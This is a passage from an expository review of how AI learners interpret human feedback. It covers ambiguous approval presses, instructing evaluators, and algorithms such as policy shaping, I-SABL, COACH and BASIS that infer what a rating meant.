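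Users' comments contain more information than a button press, but even a bare verdict helped the models fix errors. When told only that the answer was wrong, the large model fixed 89.7 percent of the planted errors, compared with 86.3 percent without feedback. The small model improved from 49.2 to 59.5 percent in this part of the experiment. Most of these verdicts were correct, because the researchers had planted the errors themselves, and a manual check of 64 altered answers confirmed that 92 percent were wrong. A real user might instead give a thumbs-down because the answer was slow, refused an improper request, or was correct but unwelcome. A model told only that something was wrong could then make a good answer worse by trying to fix it.

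## Telling evaluators what to judge and limiting what they see

A designer can make a key press less ambiguous by telling evaluators what it means before they start. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried this with 26 volunteers who judged moves in Pac-Man, a maze game where a character has to eat every food pellet while avoiding a ghost. The volunteers played the game for a few minutes, then watched videos of it and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They pressed neither key about 30 percent of the time, so the researchers wanted to know what silence meant and whether instructions could change that.

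The volunteers first judged videos of Pac-Man without being told how it would interpret silence. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and asked them to press "bad" whenever it could have done better and "correct" only when they were sure it had made the best move. They told the other half that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better, and asked them to press "correct" for any reasonably good move and "bad" only for a serious mistake. Everyone then judged the same videos again, mirrored so that they looked new.

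For comparison, the researchers built a simulated judge. A program learned one strategy that always won, and the judge approved moves that matched it and disapproved of all others.

| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated judge | 444 | 372 |
| People who heard nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
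| People told that silence means "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

The figures are a learner's average score over 1,000 games. The learner used the feedback together with the game's own points. It would eventually have mastered both boards without feedback, so a higher average mostly means it learned faster.

People who were told nothing about silence raised the score by 36 points on one board and 59 on the other, while the simulated judge raised it by 18 on each. The researchers inspected the judge's feedback and found that it had punished moves belonging to other winning strategies. For example, if Pac-Man could safely clear either the left or the right side first, a judge that had learned to start on the left would punish a start on the right, while people could approve both. This could plausibly explain the difference, but the researchers did not test a simulated judge that accepted several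 strategies. Their judge also gave no feedback on situations that the program had not met while learning.

Telling evaluators that silence means "no mistake" reduced the benefit of their feedback to about the level of the simulated judge's. The wording may have led them to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, instead of only for serious mistakes. They would then have punished acceptable moves that fell short of their own favourite, much as the simulated judge did.

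Each of these two groups had only 13 people. The researchers ran 30 rounds of learning on each person's feedback and counted every round as a separate result, so their margins of error are too narrow for conclusions about people in general. Everyone first judged the videos without special instructions, so tiredness could have lowered the later scores. It would not explain why one group's feedback worked better than the other's.

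The learner did better when it treated silence as approval, even when the researchers had told people that silence meant the opposite. People may tend to stay silent when satisfied. But the moves in the videos were better than random ones, so treating every unlabelled move as good would have helped even if silence meant nothing.

### Teaching people what to count

Cederborg's instructions covered how strict to be, but not which aspects of a move to judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people a specific criterion. Participants compared short journeys by a delivery vehicle, which lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. A person could judge a journey by the points collected, or by how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best possible ones.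 A vehicle that drives away from its destination to pick up a coin can collect more points in a short journey than one that heads straight there, even though heading straight there is the better decision.

In one experiment, the researchers displayed one of these two measures beside each journey, without telling people to use it. People's choices moved towards the measure they saw. In another experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate a measure and let them practise, which also moved their choices towards that measure. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were statistically significant for some measures and settings but not others.

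Training did not always carry over to a new task. People who had learned to count points in the delivery game still did so when they judged journeys in a different game, but those who had learned to judge decisions did not. The researchers suspect that learning a harder measure and then a new game had tired people out.

Following the taught criterion did not guarantee good teaching either. A learner more often reached near-optimal behaviour when it used the choices of people trained to judge decisions. People trained to count points also followed their measure more closely, but the learner that used their choices did comparatively poorly. Training can therefore bring what evaluators judge closer to what the designer assumes they judge, even when the criterion is a poor one for teaching the learner. The researchers could also give participants the exact value of every coin and move, which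 most designers can't do, and which nobody can do for a criterion like "helpful".

### One question at a time

An evaluator who has several criteria but can give only one rating has to combine them, which asking a separate question about each criterion avoids. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) recommends that designers split annotation into separate dimensions, and describes how the AI laboratory DeepMind asked raters whether a response broke particular rules, such as a ban on financial advice.

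Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduced reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback in *RLBFF* (ICLR 2026). Their method extracts answers to separate questions from comments that people have already written. They started with a public dataset in which more than 7,000 people had commented on pairs of responses to about 41,000 prompts, with up to three comments on each response.

A language model listed the principles mentioned in each comment and recorded whether the response satisfied them. For example, if a comment said that some code met the user's requirements but needed explanatory notes, the model would record "yes" for meeting the requirements and "no" for including notes. It also had to quote the passage supporting each answer. The researchers discarded principles whose quotation did not match the comment and those that a response only partly satisfied. They also removed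 "helpfulness" because it was an overall verdict rather than a specific aspect of the response.

They then kept a principle only if every other person who had commented on the response had mentioned something similar. Mainly because of this filter, only about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles remained. When three volunteers checked 126 of the results, their majority verdict agreed with the language model's extraction 88.9 percent of the time.

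Next, the researchers trained a reward model to read a prompt, a response and one principle, and to predict "yes" or "no". The reward is

log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 80 percent and "no" 20 percent, the reward is about 1.39. At 50 percent each, it is zero.

The table compares this model with an ordinary reward model trained on people's choices between the same responses. Each figure is the percentage of test items on which a model scored the better response higher.

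| Test | Ordinary reward model | Always asked about accuracy | Asked about a principle that suits the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 78.5 | 81.9 | 83.6 |
| JudgeBench | 68.9 | 70.9 | 76.3 |

Some of the improvement comes from choosing a suitable principle for each kind of task during the test, and an ordinary reward model cannot use such a principle. When the researchers asked about accuracy on every task, the model kept about two thirds of its advantage on RM-Bench but only about a quarter on JudgeBench.

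The largest difference was on RM-Bench's hard items, where the worse response has the more elaborate style. The new model got 80.5 percent of these right and the ordinary one 64.2 percent, although the ordinary model did slightly better on the easy items. Asking about a specific principle seems to make a reward model less likely to mistake style for quality.

A slower version that reasons before answering scored even higher on both tests, at 86.2 and 81.4 percent. But it did worse than the faster version on a test of named aspects such as clarity and repetition (83.8 percent against 91.6). Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason give correctness too much weight when asked about something else. AI judges, like human ones, can apparently judge something other than what they were asked to.

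The researchers also used the slower version to train a language model. The model's score on Arena Hard, a test graded by an AI judge, rose from 44 to 55.6. They compared the trained model with its untrained version and with other companies' models. These comparisons do not show how much of the gain came from the principles, because training with an ordinary reward might also have raised the score.

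### Who writes the rubric

Other recent projects use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, to decide the reward. Among the examples that Wang and colleagues discuss, RewardAnything uses 200 criteria written by its developers, while DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 generate criteria for each task before grading the responses. Wang's method takes its criteria from evaluators' comments, so it can include aspects that the designer never thought of.

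On JudgeBench, three of these rubric-based systems scored between 61 and 66 percent, while Wang's best model scored 81.4 percent. This gap does not establish that evaluators' comments are the best source of criteria, because the systems were built on different language models and some of the gap comes from the order in which the responses were shown. RewardAnything chose correctly 77.1 percent of the time when the better response came first and 65.1 percent when it came second, and the test required it to be right in both orders. Wang's model avoids this problem by scoring each response separately.

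Wang's method still loses criteria, because its filter removes anything that only one person noticed. If one of three people points out that a recipe takes two hours longer than it promises, the filter removes that complaint. A looser filter kept nearly three times as much data, and the scores fell slightly, to 82.8 on RM-Bench and 72.3 on JudgeBench. But these tests mostly measure correctness, so they are unlikely to show whether the filter has removed a minority's reasonable taste or an unusual but important objection.

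Having evaluators judge each aspect separately also leaves open how much each aspect should count. Someone has to decide whether a clear response with a small mistake is better than a muddled one with no mistakes. In Wang's training, each prompt came with its own principle, so a principle's influence depended partly on how often it appeared in the data. People mention clarity often, but that does not mean it should count for more than a danger they rarely mention.

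### Muting the video

Other things can still affect an evaluator's answer after the criterion is named, as delay affected ratings of thoughtfulness, but a designer can hide the distraction. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2021) did this in *SGToolkit* when they tested software that makes virtual characters gesture while speaking. One group of people watched muted videos and rated how human the movement looked, so speech could not affect their ratings. Another group watched with the sound on and rated how well the gestures suited the speech. Because each group answered only one of the questions, nobody could confuse the two criteria.

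One group found that gestures the software produced without human help looked about as human as recorded human movement. The other group found that they suited the speech less well, giving them a median rating of 46 out of 100, compared with 56 for the recorded movement. A single overall rating could have hidden this weakness.

*The GENEA Challenge 2023* (Kucherenko, Woo and colleagues, 2023) also used silent videos to compare gesture systems, citing earlier evidence that speech content can influence how people perceive gestures. The systems ranked quite differently on how human their movement looked and how well it suited the speech, which the researchers take as evidence that they had separated the two criteria. However, nobody rated how human the same movement looked with the sound on, so the results do not show how much muting helped.

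Asking separate questions may not be enough when all evaluators see and hear everything. In Yunus, Clavel and Pelachaud (2020), *Sequence-to-Sequence Predictive Model*, 31 people watched pairs of videos that had the same speech and gesture shapes and differed only in when the gestures occurred. One video in each pair used timing predicted by a model, and the other used shuffled timing. The same people answered three questions about timing, three about naturalness and three about how well the gestures matched the content of the speech. Each set of three answers gave a total between 3 and 15.

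With the predicted timing, the total for timing rose by 1.84 points, but the totals for naturalness and content also rose, by 1.23 and 1.60. Some of this may be sound judgement, since a gesture no longer fits the meaning if a character spreads its arms while saying "small" instead of "huge". But a designer who wanted to reward only the shape of the gestures could not have used the content ratings, because they also depended on timing.

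### Fixing or randomising the delay

A designer can hide response latency from paid raters by showing them saved answers, which appear immediately however long the system took to write them. A live system can instead show every answer after the same delay, such as 8 seconds if its answers take between 2 and 8 seconds.

In the earlier example of an impatient evaluator, the learner chose correctly only 44 percent of the time in the worst case, where the correct action was usually slow. If both actions took equally long, that figure would rise to 99 percent. However, a longer wait could make people more impatient. If they judged timing on 90 percent of presses instead of 60, the learner would choose correctly only 78 percent of the time.

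The system could also set the total wait for each answer at random, for instance to 8 or 12 seconds. Answers that take longer to write would then have no disadvantage on average, and the designer could measure how much the extra wait changes approval. Adding a random pause to each answer's normal delay would not remove the disadvantage, because an answer that takes 8 seconds to write would still arrive 6 seconds later, on average, than one that takes 2.

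Holding back answers annoys users, who gain nothing from the wait. It also removes any reward for speed. If the designer wants the system to be fast, they can measure its speed with a clock and reward it separately, which is more accurate than asking people to judge it.

To help evaluators judge an operation they never see, the designer has to show them more rather than less. The Kyoto robot, for example, could have displayed whether it was memorising a word or recalling one. This would have helped only if the students had understood the display and used it in their judgements.

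### The case for leaving evaluators free

Apart from the methods that draw criteria from evaluators' own comments, these remedies rely on the designer knowing what people should judge, and there are good reasons to doubt that the designer does. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, whom Coyne quotes, thought human feedback most useful for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". If a list of rules could capture everything that matters, the designer could program the rules and would not need evaluators.

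A list also gives the designer's values priority over everyone else's. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this in describing their work on InstructGPT as "aligning to our preferences". An evaluator who follows the list faithfully also cannot reward or punish an aspect that is missing from it, whereas an evaluator without a list can still press "bad" after noticing a fault that nobody foresaw.

The Pac-Man experiment supports this argument. The simulated judge had a precise standard that always led to a win, yet it taught less well than people who used their own judgement. But those people all wanted Pac-Man to win, and they could see when the ghost caught it. Raters of language models often can't tell whether an answer is right. When Hosking's crowdworkers were free to choose their own criteria, factual mistakes had little effect on their scores. Evaluators who choose their own criteria can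 use knowledge that they can't put into words, but their judgements can also reflect biases that they may not know they have.

Detailed instructions do not reliably remove these differences, even among experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists shared a rubric that described every score from 1 to 5 for eight qualities, and they spent 90 minutes practising with it together. Their agreement still ranged from only 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.4 counts as poor. They disagreed more about responses to suicidal thoughts than about responses concerning attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, although safety rules for suicide are clearer.

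Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different priorities. One looked first for possible harm, another asked whether the response would encourage someone to seek help, and the third emphasised the person's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues argue that more practice or discussion would not resolve such differences, and that averaging the scores produces a standard that none of the experts holds. However, all the psychiatrists in the study used a rubric, and their disagreement might have been even greater without it.

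The psychiatrists agreed least about "boundaries", meaning whether a response made clear what an AI can't do. One psychiatrist gave 92 percent of the responses a 2 because they did not explicitly say that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Asking two yes-or-no questions, whether the response gave the explicit reminder and whether it suggested professional help, would probably have produced much more agreement. The answers would not have settled whether an AI should give the reminder, but the designer would have seen exactly what the psychiatrists disagreed about.

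Asking raters more questions does not necessarily produce more information, because they may base all their answers on one overall impression. The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and likelihood of a possible harm had a correlation of 0.914. This may be because the more severe harms in these responses were also more likely. But one psychiatrist's scores for empathy and boundaries were almost as closely correlated (0.901), so the second score added little information to the first. Another psychiatrist's scores for the same two qualities were nearly uncorrelated (0.051).

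How much to instruct evaluators therefore depends on why the designer wants their judgement. Coyne distinguishes three roles. If evaluators apply the designer's own standards to more cases, the designer should explain those standards and can overrule mistakes. If they provide evidence, they need questions that draw on what they know, such as whether a statement is true or whether most people would find it offensive. If they decide on behalf of the public, they should be a representative group, and the designer should not remove people for disagreeing. Coyne points out that OpenAI asked its contractors to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whether to use the company's standards, their own or the community's.

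Designers can also let evaluators use their own criteria but ask them to state those criteria before they begin. Jafari and colleagues recommend this for experts, and suggest storing each rating with the approach behind it. The criteria that Georgiou's participants described for scoring the card game matched their scores, so such statements can be informative. They are less useful when people don't know what influences their ratings.

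## Learning algorithms that infer what an evaluator meant

A designer can also change how the learner interprets feedback, without giving evaluators more instructions. These methods replace the missing instructions with an assumption about how people give feedback, and they can fail when that assumption is wrong.

### Labels with random mistakes

Policy shaping, the method that Griffith and colleagues introduced, treats each press as a label that is correct with probability *C*. If *d* is the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

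*C*ᵈ / (*C*ᵈ + (1 − *C*)ᵈ)

With *C* = 0.8, a "wrong" label after two "right" ones lowers this probability from 94 percent to 80 percent. With *C* = 0.55, two "right" labels raise it only to 60 percent, and it reaches 94 percent only when "right" labels outnumber "wrong" ones by about 14.

The learner then multiplies these probabilities by the ones it has learned from its own experience. If a game's points favour the first of two moves by 60 to 40 and the labels favour the second by 80 to 20, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the learner chooses the second move 73 percent of the time. The game's points can therefore correct an evaluator's mistakes, but a learner trained only on approval lacks this second source of information.

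Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated evaluator that knew the right moves. They measured improvement on a scale where 0 means no better than learning without feedback. When the evaluator labelled every move correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man, and the best of three rival methods scored 0.58. When only 55 percent of the labels were correct, policy shaping scored −0.01 and the best rival scored −0.33. The rivals kept settings chosen for perfect labels, which put them at a disadvantage. Even so, one of them outscored policy shaping in Pac-Man when the evaluator labelled half the moves and was right 80 percent of the time.

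The method also needs a good estimate of *C*. When the true value was 0.8, a learner that used 0.55 gained almost nothing from the feedback. One that used 1.0 learned faster in these two games, though Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating *C* can produce bad behaviour when feedback is rare.

The simulated mistakes were random, so these tests could not show what happens when an evaluator has a steady preference for something unintended. Suppose an evaluator labels 95 percent of actions correctly when the right answer is quick but only 35 percent when it is slow, and a quarter of questions need a slow answer. The evaluator is right 80 percent of the time, so *C* = 0.8 is accurate. If the learner gives a slow, correct answer 20 times, it gets about 7 "right" labels and 13 "wrong" ones. The formula then gives odds of 4,096 to 1 against that answer.

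A separate *C* of 0.35 for slow questions would fix this. When *C* is below 0.5, the formula counts "wrong" labels in an action's favour, so the same 20 labels give odds of 41 to 1 that the answer is correct. But the designer would have to suspect that slowness matters and have some slow questions with known answers to estimate the second *C*.

### What silence means

Policy shaping ignores actions for which the evaluator presses no button. Cederborg and colleagues tried to fix the meaning of this silence by instructing evaluators. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) instead describes a learner that infers how each person uses silence. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) gives a fuller account with more experiments.

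Participants taught a cartoon dog to run towards rats that appeared at the edges of the screen. They could reward a move, punish it or do nothing. In 125 of the first 227 training sessions, they usually rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones. In 93 they responded to most moves of both kinds, in six they mainly punished mistakes, and in three they rarely responded. Many of these participants came from dog-training forums, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad is a common technique. Paid online workers responded to both kinds of move in 86 percent of sessions and mainly rewarded correct ones in 11 percent.

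Loftin's model has three numbers for each person. The first, ε, is the chance that they misjudge a move. The others, μ₊ and μ₋, are the chances that they stay silent after a move they consider correct or wrong. The probability of silence is then

(1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ after a correct move, and

εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ after a wrong one.

A person who rarely punishes, with ε = 0.05, μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9, stays silent after 14 percent of correct moves and 86 percent of wrong ones. If the dog has four possible moves and no other information, silence lowers the probability that its move was correct from 25 percent to 5 percent. If the person rarely praises instead, so that the two μ values swap, silence raises that probability from 25 percent to 67 percent.

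The basic algorithm, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), needs these values in advance. An extended version, I-SABL, infers μ₊ and μ₋ during training. Once rewards and punishments have shown which moves are correct in some situations, the algorithm can check how often the person was silent after correct and wrong moves there. In each situation, it chooses the move with the highest value of

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

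The weight β is positive if the person's silence usually follows correct moves and negative if it usually follows wrong ones.

In the first study with volunteers, the dog learned all the correct moves in 53 percent of sessions with SABL, even though SABL ignored silence. With two learners that treated presses as rewards to maximise, it did so in 17 and 19 percent. In the second study, I-SABL reached a perfect score in 50 percent of sessions and SABL in 23 percent, and I-SABL needed significantly fewer moves to reach it. The two learned about equally fast until the dog had three quarters of the moves right, which makes sense because I-SABL needs some known answers before it can infer a person's habit.

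The second study suited I-SABL because in about three quarters of its sessions people began by mainly rewarding correct moves. The gain would probably have been smaller among the paid workers, who were silent less often. The table uses results from simulated trainers to show how much the assumption about silence matters. It gives the average number of steps a learner in a larger grid took to identify the intended behaviour.

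| How the learner treats silence | Trainer responds to all moves | Trainer mainly rewards | Trainer mainly punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| Assumes it means "wrong" | 67 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Assumes it means "right" | 66 | Usually failed | 51 |
| Infers its meaning (I-SABL) | 44 | 69 | 76 |

I-SABL assumes that a person's habit stays the same, which is usually but not always true. Loftin, Peng and colleagues report in *Learning Something from Nothing* that in the first study, 10 of the 64 sessions that began with mainly rewards ended with frequent punishments as well. One participant described tolerating early mistakes because the dog was new to the task, then punishing mistakes once it had learned.

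I-SABL also learns when a person gives feedback, but not which aspect of the action they are judging. Suppose an impatient evaluator praises quick, correct answers and ignores slow ones. I-SABL may infer that silence means "wrong" and mark down the slow, correct answers. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that feedback may mean different things in different parts of a task, which their model does not allow for.

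### Praise as a comparison

MacGlashan and colleagues found that dog trainers changed their feedback on the same move according to how well the dog had behaved before. In an earlier version of the paper, they explain why this can be a sensible way to teach, using three actions of increasing value. If the actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, a learner that nearly always takes the worst one averages close to 0, so the middle action is an improvement of about 5. Once the learner nearly always takes the best one, the middle action is a loss of about 5.

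MacGlashan and colleagues built this comparison into an algorithm called Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). After each press *f*, it changes the learner's settings θ by

Δθ = α*f* ∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*)

Here π(*s*, *a*) is the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*, α is the learning rate, and ∇π is the direction in which to change the settings to make that action more likely. A positive press makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and no press leaves the settings unchanged. Dividing by π compensates for the extra presses an action gets just because the learner takes it often.

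Under this rule, anything that shifts the feedback for every action by the same amount cancels out on average. An evaluator who is equally annoyed by every response does no lasting harm, although the presses become noisier. If only the correct action is slow, the shift does not cancel, and COACH can gradually go from a small bias towards the wrong action to choosing it almost every time.

In a simulated grid, COACH did best when the feedback compared each move with the learner's current behaviour. With this feedback, TAMER, which predicts how a person will rate each action, failed to improve in 29 percent of runs. When the feedback labelled moves as right or wrong, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. When feedback came only for reaching the goal or entering a forbidden square, COACH learned poorly unless each piece of feedback also counted towards earlier moves.

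A wheeled robot also learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, and three with TAMER. In another demonstration, many quick rewards had taught a robot using TAMER to stay still near a ball, but a single later reward for staying still made it drive forward. TAMER had learned to predict a large reward, so the smaller one counted against staying still. Under COACH, any reward for staying still would have strengthened the behaviour.

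However, one of the researchers trained the robot, deliberately using the kind of feedback that COACH expects. The demonstration shows that an informed trainer can use the method well, but not that an uninstructed evaluator would. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later adapted COACH to neural networks. Reading feedback as a comparison also requires evaluators to know roughly how the learner usually behaves. Someone who trains a single dog can learn this by watching it, but a person who rates one answer from a chatbot may never have seen another.

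### Several possible criteria at once

Each of these algorithms interprets a button press in only one way. Zhang and colleagues suggested designing learners that infer what type of feedback a person gives. A learner can similarly infer the person's criterion by keeping a list of possible criteria and updating the probability of each.

Suppose the kitchen speaker's software starts with equal odds that its owner judges accuracy or speed, and that either kind of owner approves 90 percent of the answers that meet their criterion and 10 percent of those that don't. If a quick, correct answer earns a "good", the odds stay equal because both kinds of owner are equally likely to approve it. If a quick, wrong answer earns a "good", the probability that the owner judges speed rises to 90 percent, and a second "good" for a quick, wrong answer raises it to almost 99 percent.

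A press therefore helps identify the criterion only when the candidate criteria imply different verdicts on the answer. Liang and Kawaguchi's method BASIS, presented in *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (2026), uses this fact to choose what to show next. It jointly estimates which item someone wants and which criterion they use to judge how close other items come to it, then selects the test expected to reduce its uncertainty the most. For the kitchen speaker, a quick, wrong answer would provide 0.53 bits of information about the owner's criterion on average, while a quick, correct one would provide none.

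Liang and Kawaguchi tested BASIS by hiding one item among 50 and generating feedback with one of five criteria. After six tests, BASIS found the item 68.1 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for a fixed mixture of the criteria with weights tuned in advance and 79.5 percent for a version given the correct criterion. BASIS closed about half the gap between the fixed mixture and the version given the criterion.

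The gains were smaller in practical tasks. When BASIS chose worked examples to show a language model, the model's accuracy on reasoning problems was 73.1 percent, compared with 72.3 for the fixed mixture, a difference that could be chance. When it chose among eight draft responses, its choices won 63.8 percent of comparisons instead of 61.4, a more reliable gain (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 3.5 points). But the feedback came from scoring rules and an AI model instead of people, and collecting it raised the time per response from 6.3 to 9.1 seconds. An impatient evaluator might well rate responses lower because of the delay.

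Liang and Kawaguchi also prove when this kind of inference can succeed. Every wrong combination of item and criterion must predict noticeably different feedback than the true combination does on at least one test, and the learner must run such tests often enough. The chance of error then falls exponentially with the number of informative tests. If a wrong combination predicts the same feedback as the true one on every test, more presses cannot rule it out, which is the same limit that applies to any record of presses.

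Keeping several criteria available helps most when the relevant one changes. Someone boiling an egg may want speed, while the same person planning a dinner may want detail. If one answer is better on speed and the other is better on detail by the same amount, a fixed mixture of the two criteria cannot rank them correctly on both occasions. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) presents a different method, which explicitly learns how the context changes each feature of the reward.

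BASIS can choose only among the criteria on its list. If the kitchen speaker's owner judges friendliness and the quick, wrong answer was friendly, the software would still assign a 90 percent probability to the owner judging speed. Similarly, when the Kyoto robot split a state after a surprising punishment, it could split only by features it represented. A designer who has not thought of an unintended aspect will probably leave it off the list.

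### A separate model for each evaluator

I-SABL can adapt to one person within a session because it needs to learn only two numbers about how they give feedback. Learning what a person values takes more feedback. Most of Cobot's separate learners, for example, never received enough consistent feedback to do this.

Designers can reduce this problem by combining a person's own data with the average for everyone. Take the earlier example in which a delay raises half the evaluators' approval by 10 percentage points and lowers the other half's by 10. If approval is near 50 percent and someone's *n* presses are evenly divided between fast and slow responses, the best weighted average of the two estimates gives that person's own data a weight of

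*n* / (*n* + 100)

With 20 presses, the person's data gets a weight of only 17 percent, and the rest goes to the crowd's average, which is zero in this example. The model therefore barely corrects for the person's reaction to delay. The weight on their data reaches 50 percent at 100 presses and 80 percent at 400. Most people who gave Cobot feedback did so 20 times or fewer, so this kind of averaging would keep the learner from guessing wildly about them but would reveal little about their individual tastes.

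If the designer knows which trait determines how people react, the model can pool everyone who shares it. Gnewuch's results suggest that experience with chatbots might be such a trait. But some people in the pooled group will still differ from its average.

A personal model also does not separate what a person wants from what the designer wants the learner to learn. If a person rewards flattery, a more accurate model of that person will better predict that flattery pleases them. This may be acceptable if the designer's goal is to give each person what they approve of, but the person is still rewarding something the designer did not intend. If many people share the system, the designer also has to decide how to combine their models.

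### Adjusting for delay, length or style

Statistical adjustment tries to remove the effect of a known aspect from the feedback. Movva and colleagues adjusted for length in this way when they looked for patterns in raters' choices. For delay, a simple version is

approval = *a* + *b* × quality + *c* × delay

The designer estimates *c*, the change in approval rate per extra second of delay, and subtracts *c* × delay from each response's approval rate. The learner then trains on the adjusted rates.

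Adjusting for delay requires a record of how long each person waited. A server's log of when it sent an answer may not be enough, because the person's connection could add to the delay. If half the variation in the recorded delays is random measurement error, ordinary regression will estimate the effect of delay at only about half its true size, so the adjustment will remove only about half of that effect.

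The delay must also vary independently of quality, unless the designer has a separate measure of quality. Suppose each second of waiting lowers approval by 3 percentage points, but each extra second of processing improves the response enough to raise approval by 5 points. The designer sees approval rise by 2 points per second and might wrongly conclude that people like waiting. The table shows what happens if the designer adjusts for this apparent preference.

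| | Response after 2 seconds | Response after 10 seconds | Lead of the slow response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval if nobody had to wait | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Approval the designer observes | 34% | 50% | 16 points |
| After adjusting by the observed trend | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| After adjusting by the true effect of waiting | 40% | 80% | 40 points |

The mistaken adjustment is worse than no adjustment because it removes the better response's remaining lead. The designer could find the delay's true effect by varying the delay at random while keeping the responses the same.

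The designer can sometimes measure quality directly, for instance by checking the answers to sums, and include it in the regression. This works only if delay and quality are not too closely related. If their correlation is 0.9, estimating the effect of delay takes about five times as many presses as it would if they were unrelated. At 0.99 it takes about 50 times as many, and if they always change together, no amount of data can separate their effects.

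Comparisons need less of this adjustment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that choices between two responses identify only the difference in their rewards, so the designer needs to correct only for differences between the responses in delay, length or style. Designers might also combine presses with comparisons. *MAVRL* (2026) learns one reward from several types of feedback, including demonstrations, comparisons and ratings, using a separate formula for how each type depends on the reward. Comparisons could in principle help correct a bias in the presses if the formulas describe both kinds of feedback well.

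Even an accurate adjustment can remove something people value. Suppose a longer recipe receives 10 points more approval than a short one, 6 because it includes a missing step and 4 because it looks thorough. Adjusting for length removes all 10 points, so the learner is no longer rewarded for including the step. A designer who could record missing steps separately might remove only the other 4, but regression can't determine whether looking thorough should count. The same applies to speed. The owner of a kitchen speaker may have a good reason to want a quick answer while water is boiling, and the designer should then treat speed as part of the goal rather than a distortion.

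### Asking what a press referred to

A learner can also ask the evaluator what a rating meant. After a "bad", the kitchen speaker could ask, "Was the answer wrong, or was I too slow?" In Liang and Kawaguchi's framework, a structured question is one of the possible tests, so the learner can use the same calculation to decide whether a question is more useful than another example.

Suppose a person disapproves of an answer that was correct but slow, and the learner considers it equally likely that the person disliked the delay or thought the answer was wrong. If people identify their reason correctly 90 percent of the time, asking for it provides 0.53 bits of information. The learner could gain just as much by giving the same answer quickly next time, if a person who had disliked the delay would then approve 90 percent of the time and one who had thought the answer was wrong would approve 10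 percent of the time. Asking is more useful when the learner cannot change its speed, as the Kyoto robot could not, or when a second bad answer would be harmful.

Questions take time and may annoy people, so a learner should ask only when the reply could change what it does. For example, if the speaker's answer was both wrong and slow, it should correct the answer whichever fault led the person to press "bad", so it doesn't need to ask. Asking after every "bad" might also discourage people from pressing the button, especially if they usually give no feedback.

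The reply can still be wrong, because people do not always know what influenced them. Someone who felt impatient may sincerely reply that the answer was unhelpful. The question also has to include the right options or let people answer in their own words. In Don-Yehiya's test with planted errors, the comments that helped language models described faults the researchers already knew about, whereas an evaluator may have to guess why they pressed the button.
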